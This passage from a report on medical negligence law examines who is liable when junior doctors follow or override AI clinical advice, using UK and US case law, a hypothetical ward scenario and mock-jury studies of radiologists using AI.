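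In *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026), the law firm Clyde & Co applies the taskforce's statement to hospitals. The firm interprets it to mean that clinicians risk being found negligent if they do not understand an AI tool well enough or do not check its output properly.

### The junior doctor in Wilsher

Martin Wilsher was born nearly three months early in December 1978 and needed extra oxygen. Too little could have killed him or damaged his brain, and too much could have damaged his eyes. A junior doctor trying to measure the oxygen in Martin's blood put a catheter into a vein instead of an artery, so the readings were too low. The junior asked a senior registrar to check, according to PolyU's teaching summary, *Wilsher v Essex AHA 1988*. The registrar missed the mistake and later repeated it with a second catheter. Martin became blind in one eye and nearly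 blind in the other.

In 1986, most of the Court of Appeal judges in the case held that the standard depends on the post a doctor fills, regardless of experience. A trainee in the first months of a job must therefore be as competent as the job requires, and a trainee who "acts up" as a registrar must meet the registrar's standard. A patient at night doesn't choose the doctor and can't tell who is new, which is a reason for the rule even though it may seem harsh.

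According to *Healthcare Professional Standards in Pandemic Conditions*, Lord Justice Glidewell, one of the judges, expected inexperienced doctors to seek advice from more experienced colleagues where necessary, and thought that those who did so would very probably have met this standard. The court upheld the finding that the registrar had negligently misread the X-ray, and the health authority was vicariously liable for that negligence.

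Martin's family still did not win outright. Excess oxygen can cause his eye condition, but so can at least four other problems of premature babies, and he had all four. In the Court of Appeal's *Wilsher v Essex Area Health Authority*, two judges thought it enough that the negligence had increased the risk. Sir Nicolas Browne-Wilkinson dissented, reasoning that failure to guard against one of five possible causes is no evidence that it was the actual cause. In *Wilsher v Essex Area Health Authority* (1988), the House of Lords ordered a retrial on causation, by which time Martin was nearly ten. The trial judge had wrongly required the health authority to prove that its negligence had not caused the blindness.

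### Basic skills and subtle signs

The Court of Appeal confirmed the Wilsher standard in *FB v Princess Alexandra Hospital NHS Trust* (2017). Parents had called an ambulance at about 4.30 a.m. after their 13-month-old daughter's eyes rolled alarmingly. The 25-year-old doctor who saw her in the emergency department never found out why they had come at that hour. She diagnosed a cold-like infection and sent the girl home, but the girl had a serious bacterial infection, which led to meningitis, permanent brain damage and deafness.

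The trial judge excused the doctor, reasoning that only someone more experienced would have probed further. The appeal judges disagreed, holding that taking a history is a basic skill for hospital doctors at every level and that a question obvious to a consultant was just as obvious to a junior.

The trial judge had also excused the doctor for not noticing that the girl was unusually quiet and passive, which the judge considered a subtle sign that took experience to recognise. The Court of Appeal did not need to reconsider that finding. A trainee may therefore be excused for missing a sign that takes experience to recognise, but not for omitting a basic step. In the 3 a.m. case, the nurse has already told the doctor that the man is grey, clammy and quieter than before, so it is difficult to argue that the signs were too subtle for a junior.

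### Telephone advice based on the wrong facts

A Scottish case resembles one in which a senior doctor approves an AI's plan by phone. In January 2013 a 77-year-old woman came to hospital in Glasgow with stomach pain, black vomit and black diarrhoea. Her vital signs were normal when a junior doctor examined her. He diagnosed gastroenteritis and phoned the on-call consultant, as departmental policy required. The consultant agreed that she could go home. A blocked artery then destroyed most of her bowel, and she died two days after the consultation.

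The health board argued that the junior had discharged his duty by calling the consultant, just as a solicitor may rely on a barrister's advice. Lord Pentland rejected this, according to the Quarterly Medical Law Review's *George Andrews v Greater Glasgow Health Board* (2019), because the consultant had based his approval on inaccurate information, and the junior was liable for the inaccuracy. Davies's *A tale of two doctors* (2019) explains that the error concerned whether the patient could cope at home. The notes recorded that she wanted to leave, but her partner said he had begged the doctor to admit her.

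Lord Pentland also held that any reasonably competent hospital doctor would have advised admission. He expected the junior to suspect something serious, not to diagnose a blocked artery. This leaves some doubt about whether a trainee who tells the senior everything and gets bad advice is liable. Glidewell's remarks suggest that the trainee is probably not liable. On Lord Pentland's reasoning, the trainee might still be liable if any competent doctor would have avoided the mistake. Lord Pentland's decision is persuasive but not binding in England.

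### The standard for American residents

In the United States, the standard of care for residents varies by state. Many courts hold them to the standard of a qualified doctor in the specialty. Indiana's Court of Appeals, in *Centman v. Cobb* (1991), required doctors with temporary training permits to show the skill of a fully licensed physician. Pennsylvania's Superior Court, in *Jistarri v. Nappi* (1988), held an orthopaedic resident to a standard between that of a general practitioner and that of a fully trained specialist. Wisconsin's Supreme Court was more lenient in *Phelps v. Physicians Insurance Company* (2005), where it judged an unlicensed first-year resident against others at the same stage.

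The same decision could therefore be negligent in one state and acceptable in another. This difference probably matters less when a resident fails to call for help than when they miss a diagnosis. Even a lenient court can expect a first-year resident to know when to ask for help, because that is a large part of the job.

New York gives residents some protection when they act under an attending's direction. New York Appellate Digest's *Resident Physicians Did Not Exercise Independent Judgment* describes a case in which an appeal court dismissed a claim against residents who had used no independent judgement and had no duty to intervene in the attending's treatment. But in *Somoza v. St. Vincent's Hosp. & Med. Ctr. of New York* (1993), the New York Appellate Division allowed a claim to continue against a resident whose patient had a private attending. One judge dissented, arguing that neither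 a resident nor the hospital is liable for carrying out a private attending's orders.

A resident who follows an AI adviser would find it hard to use this defence, because deciding to act on its suggestion is an exercise of judgement. Unlike an attending, the AI adviser cannot take charge of a patient or give orders.

### Claims against the senior, the hospital and the developer

A senior is liable for their own negligence, not automatically for the trainee's. A claimant might say that the senior gave careless advice, refused to come in, or left a trainee with a task beyond the trainee's competence. A claim against a senior whom nobody called is usually hard to win unless they were responsible for the arrangements that made calling unlikely.

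The New York case of *Maxwell v. Cole* shows how a patient can bring such a claim against someone who never met her. Diane Maxwell alleged that her surgeon punctured her bladder during a routine sterilisation, and that residents and interns failed to call more experienced doctors over the next 24 hours as her condition worsened. She went into septic shock and claimed severe scarring. She sued the chairman of the department, among others, partly for failing to provide rules on when residents must promptly consult attendings.

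In *Maxwell v. Cole* (1984), the chairman argued that he could not be liable for malpractice because he had not treated the patient. The New York Supreme Court refused to dismiss the claim, accepting that failing to provide suitable supervision rules could breach medical standards. The decision carries limited weight because the court is a trial-level court despite its name, the allegations were unproven, and the judge had yet to find out whether the hospital had given the chairman this responsibility. Still, the court's reasoning would apply easily to a hospital that gave residents an AI adviser without saying which patients they must discuss with a person.

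A hospital can be liable in two ways. It can be vicariously liable for a staff member's negligence, which the claimant must prove, or it can breach its own duty, for instance by putting a doctor in a post they lack the skill for. In the UK the hospital pays the compensation either way. In the US, which doctor was at fault can matter a great deal, because an attending may be in private practice with separate insurance.

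A hospital cannot be vicariously liable for the AI itself, because vicarious liability requires another legal person who committed the wrong. But English hospitals owe patients a "non-delegable" duty, so they remain answerable for care they have passed to someone else. In the taskforce's example, as Mandagere describes it, an NHS trust that buys a diagnostic AI tool cannot escape liability to a patient by blaming the developer for a defect. The trust may be able to recover the money from the developer afterwards, through a contractual indemnity or a claim under the Civil Liability (Contribution) Act 1978.

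Law firms read this duty differently. Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026) says that a hospital is likely to be liable for such harm even if it was not negligent in allowing the use of AI. Clyde & Co expects a defendant to argue that nobody breached a duty, and so the claim fails, if the clinician reasonably relied on a wrong output. Both may be partly right. A non-delegable duty usually makes the hospital liable for someone else's carelessness, including a contractor's, but does not guarantee a good result. The question is hardest when a tool gives a wrong answer even though the developer built it, the hospital chose it and the trainee used it with care.

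A claimant could also sue the developer. Under the Consumer Protection Act 1987, they need not prove negligence, only that a defective product caused the harm. But the Act was written for physical goods and is hard to apply to software alone. Clyde & Co thinks that a chatbot may fall outside it, while a scanner with built-in AI may fall within it. Medical Protection's *“Widening gulf” between AI and the law* (2026) warns that clinicians could end up carrying all the legal responsibility for faulty AI. The gap in the law is real, although Medical Protection has an interest in spreading the liability because it defends doctors against claims.

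Otherwise the claimant must prove that the developer was negligent. The taskforce suggests that the developer of a scan-reading tool may owe a duty if it should have known that errors were likely, harmful and difficult for radiologists to detect. An error that is hard to detect therefore strengthens the case against the developer and weakens the case against the clinician. The taskforce thinks that developers of general-purpose models will not usually be liable for unforeseeable downstream harm. But use by doctors may no longer count as unforeseeable, now that so many of them put clinical questions to these models.

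### Bawa-Garba and the limits of an employer's protection

An NHS trust can pay damages on a trainee's behalf, but it cannot take on the trainee's criminal conviction or professional sanction. Hadiza Bawa-Garba's case, which involved no AI, made many British trainees aware of this. In February 2011 she was a paediatric registrar at Leicester Royal Infirmary and had recently returned from 14 months of maternity leave, according to *Bawa-Garba v General Medical Council* (2018). Jack Adcock, aged six, came into the Children's Assessment Unit and died of sepsis the same day.

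Bawa-Garba was slow to recognise how ill the boy was. The hospital's computer system had also failed, and blood results she had requested in the morning did not reach her until late afternoon. She then told the consultant about abnormal results at a handover meeting but did not ask him to see the boy, and he did not go. In November 2015 a jury convicted her of gross negligence manslaughter, which requires negligence so serious that the jury considers it criminal. She received a two-year suspended prison sentence (Crimeline, *Bawa-Garba v General Medical Council*).

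A professional tribunal suspended her for 12 months. The General Medical Council (GMC), which regulates UK doctors, appealed because it thought the tribunal had wrongly gone back over the jury's findings. In January 2018 the High Court ordered her removal from the medical register. The Court of Appeal overturned that decision in August, according to the GMC's *Our appeal of the original sanction*.

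She was convicted despite the failures around her, although the tribunal counted them in her favour when it chose a sanction. If a trainee followed a faulty AI tool, the fault could similarly count as mitigation but not as a complete defence. Prosecutions like this are rare, and few mistakes with an AI adviser would come near the criminal threshold. The case also shows that mentioning a bad result to a senior may help little if the trainee doesn't ask the senior to come.

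### Version one of the 3 a.m. case: following wrong advice

Suppose the man in the 3 a.m. case has a leak where his bowel was joined, and he dies. The hospital supplied the AI adviser. The versions of this case differ in the adviser's answer and the doctor's response, and no court has decided any of them.

In this version, the AI adviser attributes the man's appearance to pain and recommends far too much morphine. The doctor prescribes it, and the man stops breathing. The family must prove that no responsible body of doctors would have given that dose. Checking a dose is about as basic as taking a history, so inexperience would be little help to the doctor's defence. The anaesthesia experiment, in which juniors missed most of the planted errors, would be little help either, because doctors can be expected to make a check even if many of them fail to make it.

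The main legal risk falls on the hospital, which is liable for the doctor's negligence. The family could also allege that the hospital bought an unsuitable tool or failed to train staff to use it. They should make that allegation early and separately. In *FB*, the ambulance record was missing from the papers the doctor saw, but the family had not included this failure in their claim, and the judge said he would not have let them add it during the trial.

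Causation could be difficult to prove because the leak might have killed him too. If the experts cannot say whether the leak or the overdose killed him, the family has the same problem as Martin Wilsher. If the morphine and the infection together stopped his breathing, the family could argue that the overdose made a "material contribution", meaning more than a negligible one. English courts sometimes accept this argument when medical science cannot separate the effects of two causes. The taskforce sees no reason in principle why it should not apply to AI.

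### Version two: overriding correct advice

Here the AI adviser suggests that the man may have a leak and recommends a call to the registrar and an urgent scan. The doctor thinks this is excessive and waits. The family must still prove that waiting was unreasonable. A court judges the decision on what the doctor could have known at the time, so it is not enough that the AI turned out to be right. Doctors in the Imperial simulation also often overrode safe advice, so an override alone is weak evidence of carelessness.

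But the warning would make the case harder to defend. *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI* states that courts take account of any knowledge a defendant has beyond the ordinary. In *FB*, the court refused to raise the standard because a doctor had spent six months in paediatrics, but general experience is different from a specific warning about a particular patient. A doctor who had read that the bowel might be leaking, and whose nurse was worried, would need a logical reason for doing nothing. The tool's frequent errors might be such a reason, if the doctor had also examined the patient and considered a leak.

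The hospital is again vicariously liable if the doctor was negligent. The developer is unlikely to be liable, because its tool gave good advice. The family must also prove that an earlier scan would probably have led to surgery in time to save him.

### Version three: no call because the tool was reassuring

This is closest to the original case. The AI adviser suggests waiting two hours, and the doctor decides not to phone anyone. The doctor might argue that consulting the AI counted as seeking advice, as Glidewell recommended. That argument would be weak at best, because Glidewell meant advice from a more experienced colleague, who can ask questions, examine the patient and take over the case.

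The two sides would mainly dispute whether a competent first-year doctor could have waited. The defence would point to the low NEWS, which did not require a call, and to the model's low-risk rating. Some experts might support two hours of close observation. The family would answer that the patient was grey and clammy two days after bowel surgery, that an experienced nurse was worried and that the doctor was unsure. They would also cite the Glasgow case, where near-normal vital signs did not excuse a junior who should have suspected a serious abdominal problem. The family's argument seems stronger, but not overwhelmingly so.

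The hospital risks liability for the doctor's conduct, and possibly for the nurse's, since she could have called the rapid response team herself. It could also face a claim like Diane Maxwell's if it had no rule on when staff still had to make a call after getting an AI answer. The registrar and consultant face a fairly low risk of liability because nobody told them about the patient.

To prove causation, the family in the 3 a.m. case must show what would have happened if the trainee had called a senior. Bolitho involved much the same problem. A nurse had twice called a registrar to a small boy with breathing difficulties, and the registrar did not come. The House of Lords considered what the registrar would have done if she had come, and whether that would have been negligent. The family would therefore have to show that a senior would have ordered a scan, or that any competent senior should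 have, and that treatment would then probably have saved the patient.

The Glasgow health board argued that nobody could prove when the patient had begun to deteriorate. *“But for” vs Material Contribution and the burden of proof* (Cashman, 2019) reports that Lord Pentland called this argument "unrealistically narrow". He found that prompt admission would probably have saved her bowel and her life. He added that, even if he was wrong, a delay of about 24 hours must have materially contributed to her death. A claim based on a two-hour delay would be much harder to make.

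### Version four: the senior endorses the plan by telephone

In the last version, the doctor phones the registrar, describes the case and mentions the AI adviser's plan. The registrar agrees with it and stays in the emergency department. Wilsher suggests that the doctor has probably done enough if the account was full and accurate. The registrar would be criticised instead, for accepting the plan without seeing the patient or asking the consultant to help.

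But if the doctor reported only the low score, the low-risk rating and the suggestion to wait, the Glasgow case suggests that the doctor would be answerable for what they left out. The registrar would have approved a plan without knowing that the man was grey or that the nurse was worried. The same might apply to a trainee who presents the AI's reasoning as their own, as the orthopaedic resident described doing, because the registrar would wrongly think that a doctor had weighed the evidence independently.

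An NHS trust pays the compensation whichever of its doctors was negligent, so the family may not need to establish exactly who said what. A regulator would need to, and the separate insurers of an American resident and attending might too. The doctors may not remember what was said. In the Glasgow case, neither doctor could remember the patient or the call, and the junior relied entirely on the notes.

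A log of the AI conversation could show what the doctor knew and when. If the doctor or hospital should have kept a record but did not, an English court may judge the claimant's evidence generously and the defendant's critically. The taskforce suggests this could apply when a professional ought to have written down why they trusted an AI output.

### Whether confirmation is the safest use of AI

The best-known advice on AI and malpractice comes from Price, Gerke and Cohen (2019), in *Potential Liability for Physicians Using Artificial Intelligence*. They considered eight scenarios. The AI recommends either standard care or something else, the recommendation is right or wrong for the patient, and the doctor follows or rejects it. In four of the eight the patient gets the right treatment, so there is no injury to sue over. The other four are:

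| AI recommends | For this patient it is | The doctor | Liability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard care | Right | Rejects it | Likely |
| Standard care | Wrong | Follows it | Unlikely |
| Non-standard care | Right | Rejects it | Unlikely |
| Non-standard care | Wrong | Follows it | Likely |

The doctor is liable only if they depart from standard care, whether or not the AI was right. AuntMinnie's *4 steps for physicians to influence AI legal issues* reports that Price and colleagues therefore concluded that the "safest" legal use of AI was to confirm decisions doctors would make anyway. They did not think this was good for patients, because it discourages doctors from using AI to improve on usual care. According to MedTech Dive, they also expected the law to change and thought AI might eventually become part of the standard of care.

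The taskforce's statement supports that last prediction with the example of a radiologist who could be negligent for not using an AI system that is effective at finding tumours. Under Bolam, a radiologist who works without the system is protected from a finding of negligence as long as a responsible body of colleagues does the same and can defend it logically. That protection will weaken as good tools become routine. It is easier to imagine a duty to use a tool that the hospital has tested and endorsed than a duty to use a chatbot on a trainee's phone.

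The 2019 advice has a more immediate problem for trainees, because it assumes that the doctor already knows what standard care is. In version three, the doctor is inclined to wait and feels confirmed when the AI adviser agrees. But if a competent first-year doctor would have phoned the registrar, waiting departed from standard care, and the AI's agreement is no defence. Some of the Heidelberg trainees described using AI in roughly this way.

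If a doctor uses the tool to confirm a plan and it disagrees, keeping to the plan also leaves a warning on record. In the table, that doctor is still at low risk if the plan was standard care. The result would probably be the same under English law, provided the doctor had a sensible reason for rejecting the advice, but an American jury might see an ignored warning differently. A trainee who cannot tell whether the plan or the warning represents standard care has a reason to call someone who knows.

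## Closed claims and mock-jury experiments

Most American malpractice claims end in settlements that never enter the public record, according to Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*. Published judgments therefore come from an unusual minority of cases. Insurers see many more cases. CRICO, which insures Harvard's teaching hospitals, draws on Candello, a database of American malpractice claims. Its *Enhancing Mentorship in Medicine with Malpractice Data* (2024) covers almost 31,000 claims that closed between 2018 and 2022, whether by settlement, by judgment or because the patient dropped them.

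### Trainees in closed claims

Of those claims, 539 (1.8 percent) involved a problem with the supervision of residents or fellows. They tended to concern severe injury or death, and the average payment was significantly higher than in other claims. This may be because of poor supervision, or because teaching hospitals treat many very ill patients. A reviewer who knows that a patient died may also look harder for a supervisor's lapse.

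We can't estimate how often supervision fails from the 1.8 percent alone, because we would also need to know how much care trainees provide and how often poor supervision harms someone who never claims. Families also have difficulty spotting poor supervision. They may learn that a doctor missed a leaking bowel but not that nobody phoned the registrar, and the insurer's file may then mention only a missed diagnosis.

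In one of CRICO's cases, a surgical resident left a preventive blood thinner off the discharge medication list of a patient going to a rehabilitation facility. The orthopaedic surgeon had ordered the drug. Neither the attending nor the doctors who saw her afterwards noticed the omission, and the patient died of a clot in the lungs. If software had drafted the list and the resident had signed it, a reviewer would still see the missing drug and the attending who overlooked it, but might not be able to tell who or what wrote the first version.

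Claims this old could hardly involve today's AI advisers, because ChatGPT appeared only in November 2022 and claims take years to close. In one Alabama case, a man died in October 2015, and the state's Supreme Court was still deciding in May 2023 which of his widow's claims could proceed. At that pace, some claims over advice a chatbot gives a resident in 2026 would not close until the 2030s.

### Lawsuits over clinical AI

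Court records contain little more. *Understanding Liability Risk from Healthcare AI* (Mello and Guha, 2024) describes the case law on physical injury from AI or software as sparse. According to Stanford HAI's *Liability Risk Healthcare AI* (2024), Mello and Guha reviewed 803 court cases and studied 51 decisions, but the 51 include ordinary software and injuries outside health care. Most concerned defective or malfunctioning software, as Kusterbeck reports, and some concerned doctors who had relied on software for decisions such as whom to screen.

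In October 2025 Deepika Srivastava, an executive at the malpractice insurer The Doctors Company, said in Medical Economics' *The new malpractice frontier* that no documented American malpractice case had yet had AI at its centre. Patients have since blamed AI in court. Reuters' *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* describes two people in Texas who had strokes and sued, alleging that the AI in a surgical navigation system contributed to their injuries. The system's owner denies a link. In July 2026 a Florida man sued OpenAI over health advice from ChatGPT that he says nearly killed him, according to CBS News' *ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed a Florida man, lawsuit against OpenAI claims*. That case concerns advice to a member of the public, not to a clinician.

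There are probably other suits that reporters missed or that were settled privately. But none of these three involved a trainee following or overriding an AI output.

The Alabama case is closer to ordinary clinical advice, although its software was simple. Joshua Sampson, aged 29, went to a clinic for heart screening because his father had died of a congenital heart defect. Staff ran tests and sent the measurements to HeartWise, whose software labelled each result "normal" or "abnormal". It labelled his heart ultrasound normal. One of the clinic's doctors later testified that nobody had interpreted the ultrasound images before Sampson died, according to Justia's *Sampson v. HeartWise Health Systems Corporation, et al*. Sampson's mother testified that a nurse practitioner reviewed the report with him and, in effect, gave him a clean bill of health. He died 17 days later of an inherited heart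 condition.

The Alabama Supreme Court rejected the negligence claim against the developer, HeartWise. Bettelheim (2026), in *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes*, and HLC's *AI in health care pushes courts to redefine liability frameworks* both point to the company's licence, which left final medical decisions to doctors. But the court revived a fraud claim against HeartWise over what it had told patients about the programme, so Bettelheim's statement that the developer escaped liability is incomplete. The court also revived the negligence claims against the clinic and its doctors, because nobody had properly put them before the lower court. It was deciding only which claims could continue, not whether anyone was liable.

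The software issued a "normal" result and a clinician passed it on to the patient, but nobody with the skill to interpret the images had looked at them. That is uncomfortable for a hospital, because a trainee who accepts an AI adviser's suggestion to wait and phones nobody could create much the same sequence.

### The missed bleed and the missed cancer

Because there are so few real cases, researchers have turned to invented ones. Michael Bernstein of Brown University and his colleagues published the best-known experiment in *NEJM AI* in 2025. According to *Juror perception of radiologist liability can be affected by artificial intelligence* (Xi and Shroff, 2025), 1,334 American adults read about a radiologist who had missed either a brain bleed or lung cancer on a CT scan. The patient with the brain bleed suffered irreversible brain damage, and the patient with lung cancer died.

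The researchers randomly assigned participants to a case and to one of five versions of it, so roughly 130 people judged each version. Each of them answered one question, "Did the radiologist meet their duty of care to the patient?" The researchers counted "no" as siding with the plaintiff, the patient or family bringing the claim. Four of the versions gave these results:

| What participants read | Sided with plaintiff: brain bleed | Sided with plaintiff: lung cancer |
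|---|---|---|
| The radiologist used no AI | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| The AI also found nothing | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| The AI also found nothing, and 1% of the scans it clears are abnormal | 34.0% | 56.4% |
| The AI flagged the abnormality | 72.9% | 78.7% |

(Xi and Shroff are inconsistent about which of the first two lung cancer figures belongs to which version. The order here matches the one in Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) for the brain bleed.)

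In the fifth version, the AI flagged the abnormality, but participants also learned that half of its alarms were false. Xi and Shroff report that this information made participants less likely to side with the plaintiff.

An AI flag that the radiologist rejected raised the share of mock jurors who sided with the plaintiff by about 17 percentage points for the bleed and 14 for the cancer, compared with no AI. When the AI also missed the abnormality, slightly fewer jurors sided with the plaintiff than with no AI, but the difference was not statistically significant in either case.

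Bernstein calls the extra blame an "AI penalty" and thinks it may arise because people expect AI to get everything right. Part of it could also be a sensible response to different facts. A correct flag suggests that the bleed was detectable, and it means that the radiologist discounted a specific warning. As the English cases suggest, a court can expect more of a doctor who had such a warning.

The effect of the error rates also has more than one possible explanation. Bernstein thinks that people have more sympathy for the radiologist once they know that AI makes mistakes. That fits the version in which half the alarms were false, but it fits less well when the AI had cleared the scan, because a 1 percent error rate makes the tool look very reliable. Participants may have reasoned that the bleed must have been hard to see if such a good tool missed it. In the cancer case, giving participants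 the error rate reduced verdicts for the plaintiff by only 7 points, which could easily be chance with groups of this size.

Error rates matter more for ward alerts, which are usually less accurate. In the comparison of early warning scores at Yale New Haven, about 81 percent of the patients eCART flagged at its lower threshold did not deteriorate, compared with 88 percent of those NEWS flagged at a threshold of 5. A lawyer defending a trainee who overrode such an alert could therefore tell jurors about a much higher error rate than the 50 percent in the experiment.

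About 1 percent of patients whose NEWS stayed below 5 deteriorated, which happens to match the error rate that participants read about when the AI had cleared the scan. A doctor who had waited because of a low score might cite this figure, but it is less impressive than it looks. Only 4.6 percent of all the patients deteriorated, so declaring every patient safe would be wrong less than 5 percent of the time. The 1 percent figure also doesn't apply to a patient who is grey and clammy and whose nurse is worried.

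Any such figure depends on honest testing. A whistleblower's lawsuit against the Mayo Clinic alleges that the team behind its digital assistant, MAYA, deleted unfavourable results. According to MPR News' *Lawsuit alleges Mayo Clinic cuts corners with AI* (2026), ten whistleblower reports raised similar concerns, including an allegation that investigators tried to disguise a 67 percent error rate. The claims are unproven and no patient brought the case, but such disputes could decide which error rate a jury hears.

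### Reading the scan twice

Bernstein's team then tested whether the way a radiologist uses AI affects how much people blame the radiologist. For their 2026 study in *Nature Health*, 282 adults read about a 50-year-old with signs of a stroke. The patient needed a CT scan to rule out a bleed before receiving t-PA, a drug that dissolves clots and can make bleeding worse. The AI correctly flagged the scan, the radiologist disagreed, and the drug caused irreversible damage.

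AJMC's *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (2026) reports a mock-jury experiment that used two versions of a malpractice case. In one, the radiologist read the scan once, knowing that the AI had flagged it. In the other, the radiologist read it without AI and then again after seeing the flag, and reached the same wrong conclusion both times. After the single reading, 106 of 142 participants (75 percent) sided with the plaintiff, compared with 74 of 140 (53 percent) after the double reading. With groups of this size, the true difference is probably between 11 and 33 percentage points.

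The 53 percent is close to the 56 percent in the earlier experiment for the same sort of case without AI. Reading twice may therefore remove the extra blame for contradicting the AI, but not the ordinary blame for missing a bleed. This comparison is weaker than one within either experiment because it is between two separate studies.

The double reader also formed an opinion before seeing the AI's answer, so participants may have given credit for that independence, for the second look or for the extra effort. The experiment can't separate these explanations. It also didn't test whether a double reading helps when the AI misses the abnormality. In an interview with AJMC (2026), Bernstein acknowledged that reading twice takes longer and left it to each practice to weigh the time against the legal benefit.

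Neither experiment closely resembled a trial. Participants heard no expert witnesses, did not deliberate with other jurors and read far less than a real jury would hear. They judged only whether the care was good enough, not whether better care would have saved the patient. The differences between versions are more informative than the percentages themselves, which are not reliable estimates of a radiologist's chance of losing in court.

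### When the AI recommends a treatment

A flag on a scan tells a doctor that something may be there. An AI adviser more often recommends what to do, and a separate group of researchers has studied how people judge doctors who accept or reject that kind of advice. Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, analysed answers from 1,202 American adults, 1,358 German adults and 248 German doctors. They repeated and extended an American experiment by Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021), in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*

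Participants read about a woman with ovarian cancer whose doctor consulted the hospital's usual AI system about a chemotherapy dose. The AI recommended either the standard dose or a non-standard one, the doctor accepted or rejected the advice, and the patient was harmed in every version. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how strongly they agreed that other reasonably careful doctors could have made the same decision.

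| AI recommended | Doctor | American public | German public | German doctors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard dose | Accepted | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Standard dose | Rejected | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |
| Non-standard dose | Accepted | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| Non-standard dose | Rejected | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |

(The paper prints the German doctors' 6.07 as 60.07.)

All three groups gave their lowest rating to the doctor who was advised to give standard care and rejected that advice. This fits the predictions of Price, Gerke and Cohen, who also expected following advice to give non-standard care to be riskier than rejecting it. However, the participants judged those two decisions about equally.

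Tacconelli and colleagues go further and call the two ratings statistically equivalent. They counted ratings as equivalent if they differed by less than half a standard deviation, or about 0.8 points on this scale. That limit is wider than the 0.71-point gap between accepting and rejecting standard advice among the American public, which they treat as their main finding. Ratings for non-standard advice could therefore still differ modestly, but the data rule out strong hostility to doctors who follow an unusual recommendation from a hospital's own tool.

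The study is useful outside the United States because it included German doctors. German courts rely heavily on independent medical experts, and English clinical negligence trials normally have a judge and no jury, so other doctors' opinions carry great weight in both countries. The German doctors were more lenient overall than the public, but they too thought worse of a colleague who had rejected standard advice. They came from four academic hospitals, and the researchers caution that they may lack the forensic experience of court-appointed experts.

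### From radiologists to trainees

None of these four experiments included a trainee, a supervisor or a ward alert. The nearest example is a hypothetical teaching case. Mello's *Liability and Risk Management for Using AI Tools* describes a bedside nurse working with an invented tool that scans 60 factors in the patient's record every 15 minutes and sends an alert when the predicted risk of sepsis reaches 25 percent. The case has no jurors or verdict, so any conclusion about trainees is an inference from research on specialists.

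The inference starts from the records that software keeps. *Radiologist burnout* reports that some institutions permanently store AI findings with the images. Hospitals can also log dismissed ward alerts, as Duke's count of cancelled notifications from its earlier sepsis system shows. If a trainee dismisses an alert and the patient dies, the family's lawyer may be able to show when the warning appeared, who saw it and how soon they closed it.

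A jury would probably think worse of that trainee than of one who had received no warning, as mock jurors did of the radiologists, but how much worse is unknown. Jurors might be harsher because a beginner had ignored a warning without asking anyone, or more forgiving because they blamed the people who left the beginner alone. They may also find it more reasonable to dismiss a ward alert than a flagged bleed, because the alert gives a risk of deterioration without identifying the cause.

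Jurors may not always hear about the alert as participants did. David Simon, a law professor, told Medical Economics that an AI output could be evidence of what doctors ought to do only if using the AI were itself the standard of care. He also thinks people are sceptical of diagnoses by machine, which is hard to reconcile with Bernstein's results. Even if Simon is right about the evidence, a lawyer might still introduce the alert to show what the trainee knew.

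The double-reading result suggests that it might help a trainee to show an independent assessment made before seeing the AI's answer. This is easy with an AI adviser, because the trainee chooses when to ask. If an alert arrives first, the trainee could at least go back and examine the patient. Clicking "dismiss" a second time would not be equivalent to what the radiologist in the experiment did, which was to look at the same scan twice. The experiments did not test whether a written reason for an override reduces blame. A good reason should reduce it, but a thin one might increase it, because it would prove that the trainee had considered the danger and decided not to act.

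A trainee can also ask someone senior, which the radiologist in these stories did not do. If the registrar agreed to override the alert, jurors might consider both doctors careful, or they might blame the registrar instead of the trainee. Researchers could easily test this by giving the same ward case to several groups of mock jurors and varying only whether the trainee phoned the registrar, what the registrar said and whether the alert's error rate was mentioned.

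### Calls made for legal protection

Defensive medicine means ordering tests, treatments or consultations mainly to reduce the risk of a lawsuit. Bernstein told Bettelheim (2026), in *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy*, that defensive medicine is one of the dangers of these results. A radiologist who doubts an AI flag may order another scan anyway, at some cost to the patient and whoever pays. His co-author Grayson Baird, speaking about AI, told Penn State that for radiologists "the cost of disagreeing with it is too high".

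On a ward, the defensive choice may be to phone the registrar. A call takes a few minutes and shares the decision, whereas a trainee who overrides an alert that proves right bears the blame alone. A trainee thinking only of lawsuits would therefore call about nearly every alert. Since most ward alerts are false, many of those calls would achieve nothing, and the registrar might be slower to answer the next one.

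Defensive decisions can also harm patients directly. If the Nevada nurse Adam Hart had worried more about the record than about his dialysis patient, he could have given the fluid that the sepsis protocol required and expected little criticism. An unnecessary scan takes an unstable patient away from the ward, and unnecessary antibiotics have side effects.

This is still a prediction, because Bernstein's experiments measured what members of the public thought of radiologists, not what clinicians did in response. *Radiologist burnout* cites a survey of breast imaging specialists in which over 52 percent named fear of a lawsuit as a source of stress, and some emergency doctors at Duke had a similar fear about the patients whom Sepsis Watch flagged. These findings don't show whether such fears lead trainees to make more calls. A hospital could find out by comparing calls and test orders before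 and after it starts recording overrides, provided that it did not change the alert at the same time.

Trainees could also avoid the tool because they fear the record it leaves. Advice that contradicts a trainee's decision may become damaging evidence, and the AI's agreement offers little clear legal protection. A trainee who realised this might not ask at all, or might ask on a personal phone, where the hospital keeps no log. Using a personal phone would be worse for everyone, including the trainee, because a court might still obtain the conversation and the hospital could not learn from it.

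More defensive calling could do some good, since ward staff already hold back some calls they should make and a little legal anxiety might prompt them to make more. But that anxiety would have the most effect when an alert has sounded, and the patient in the 3 a.m. case has triggered none. On legal risk alone, his doctor should phone the registrar even though the AI adviser suggests waiting. Calling also overrides the AI, but a phone call seldom injures anyone and so seldom leads to a claim. If the doctor waits and the man dies, the adviser's agreement may not help much, since at least half of Bernstein's mock jurors sided with the plaintiff when the AI had also missed the problem and the jurors did not know its error rate.

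## Regulation and proposals to share liability with hospitals and developers

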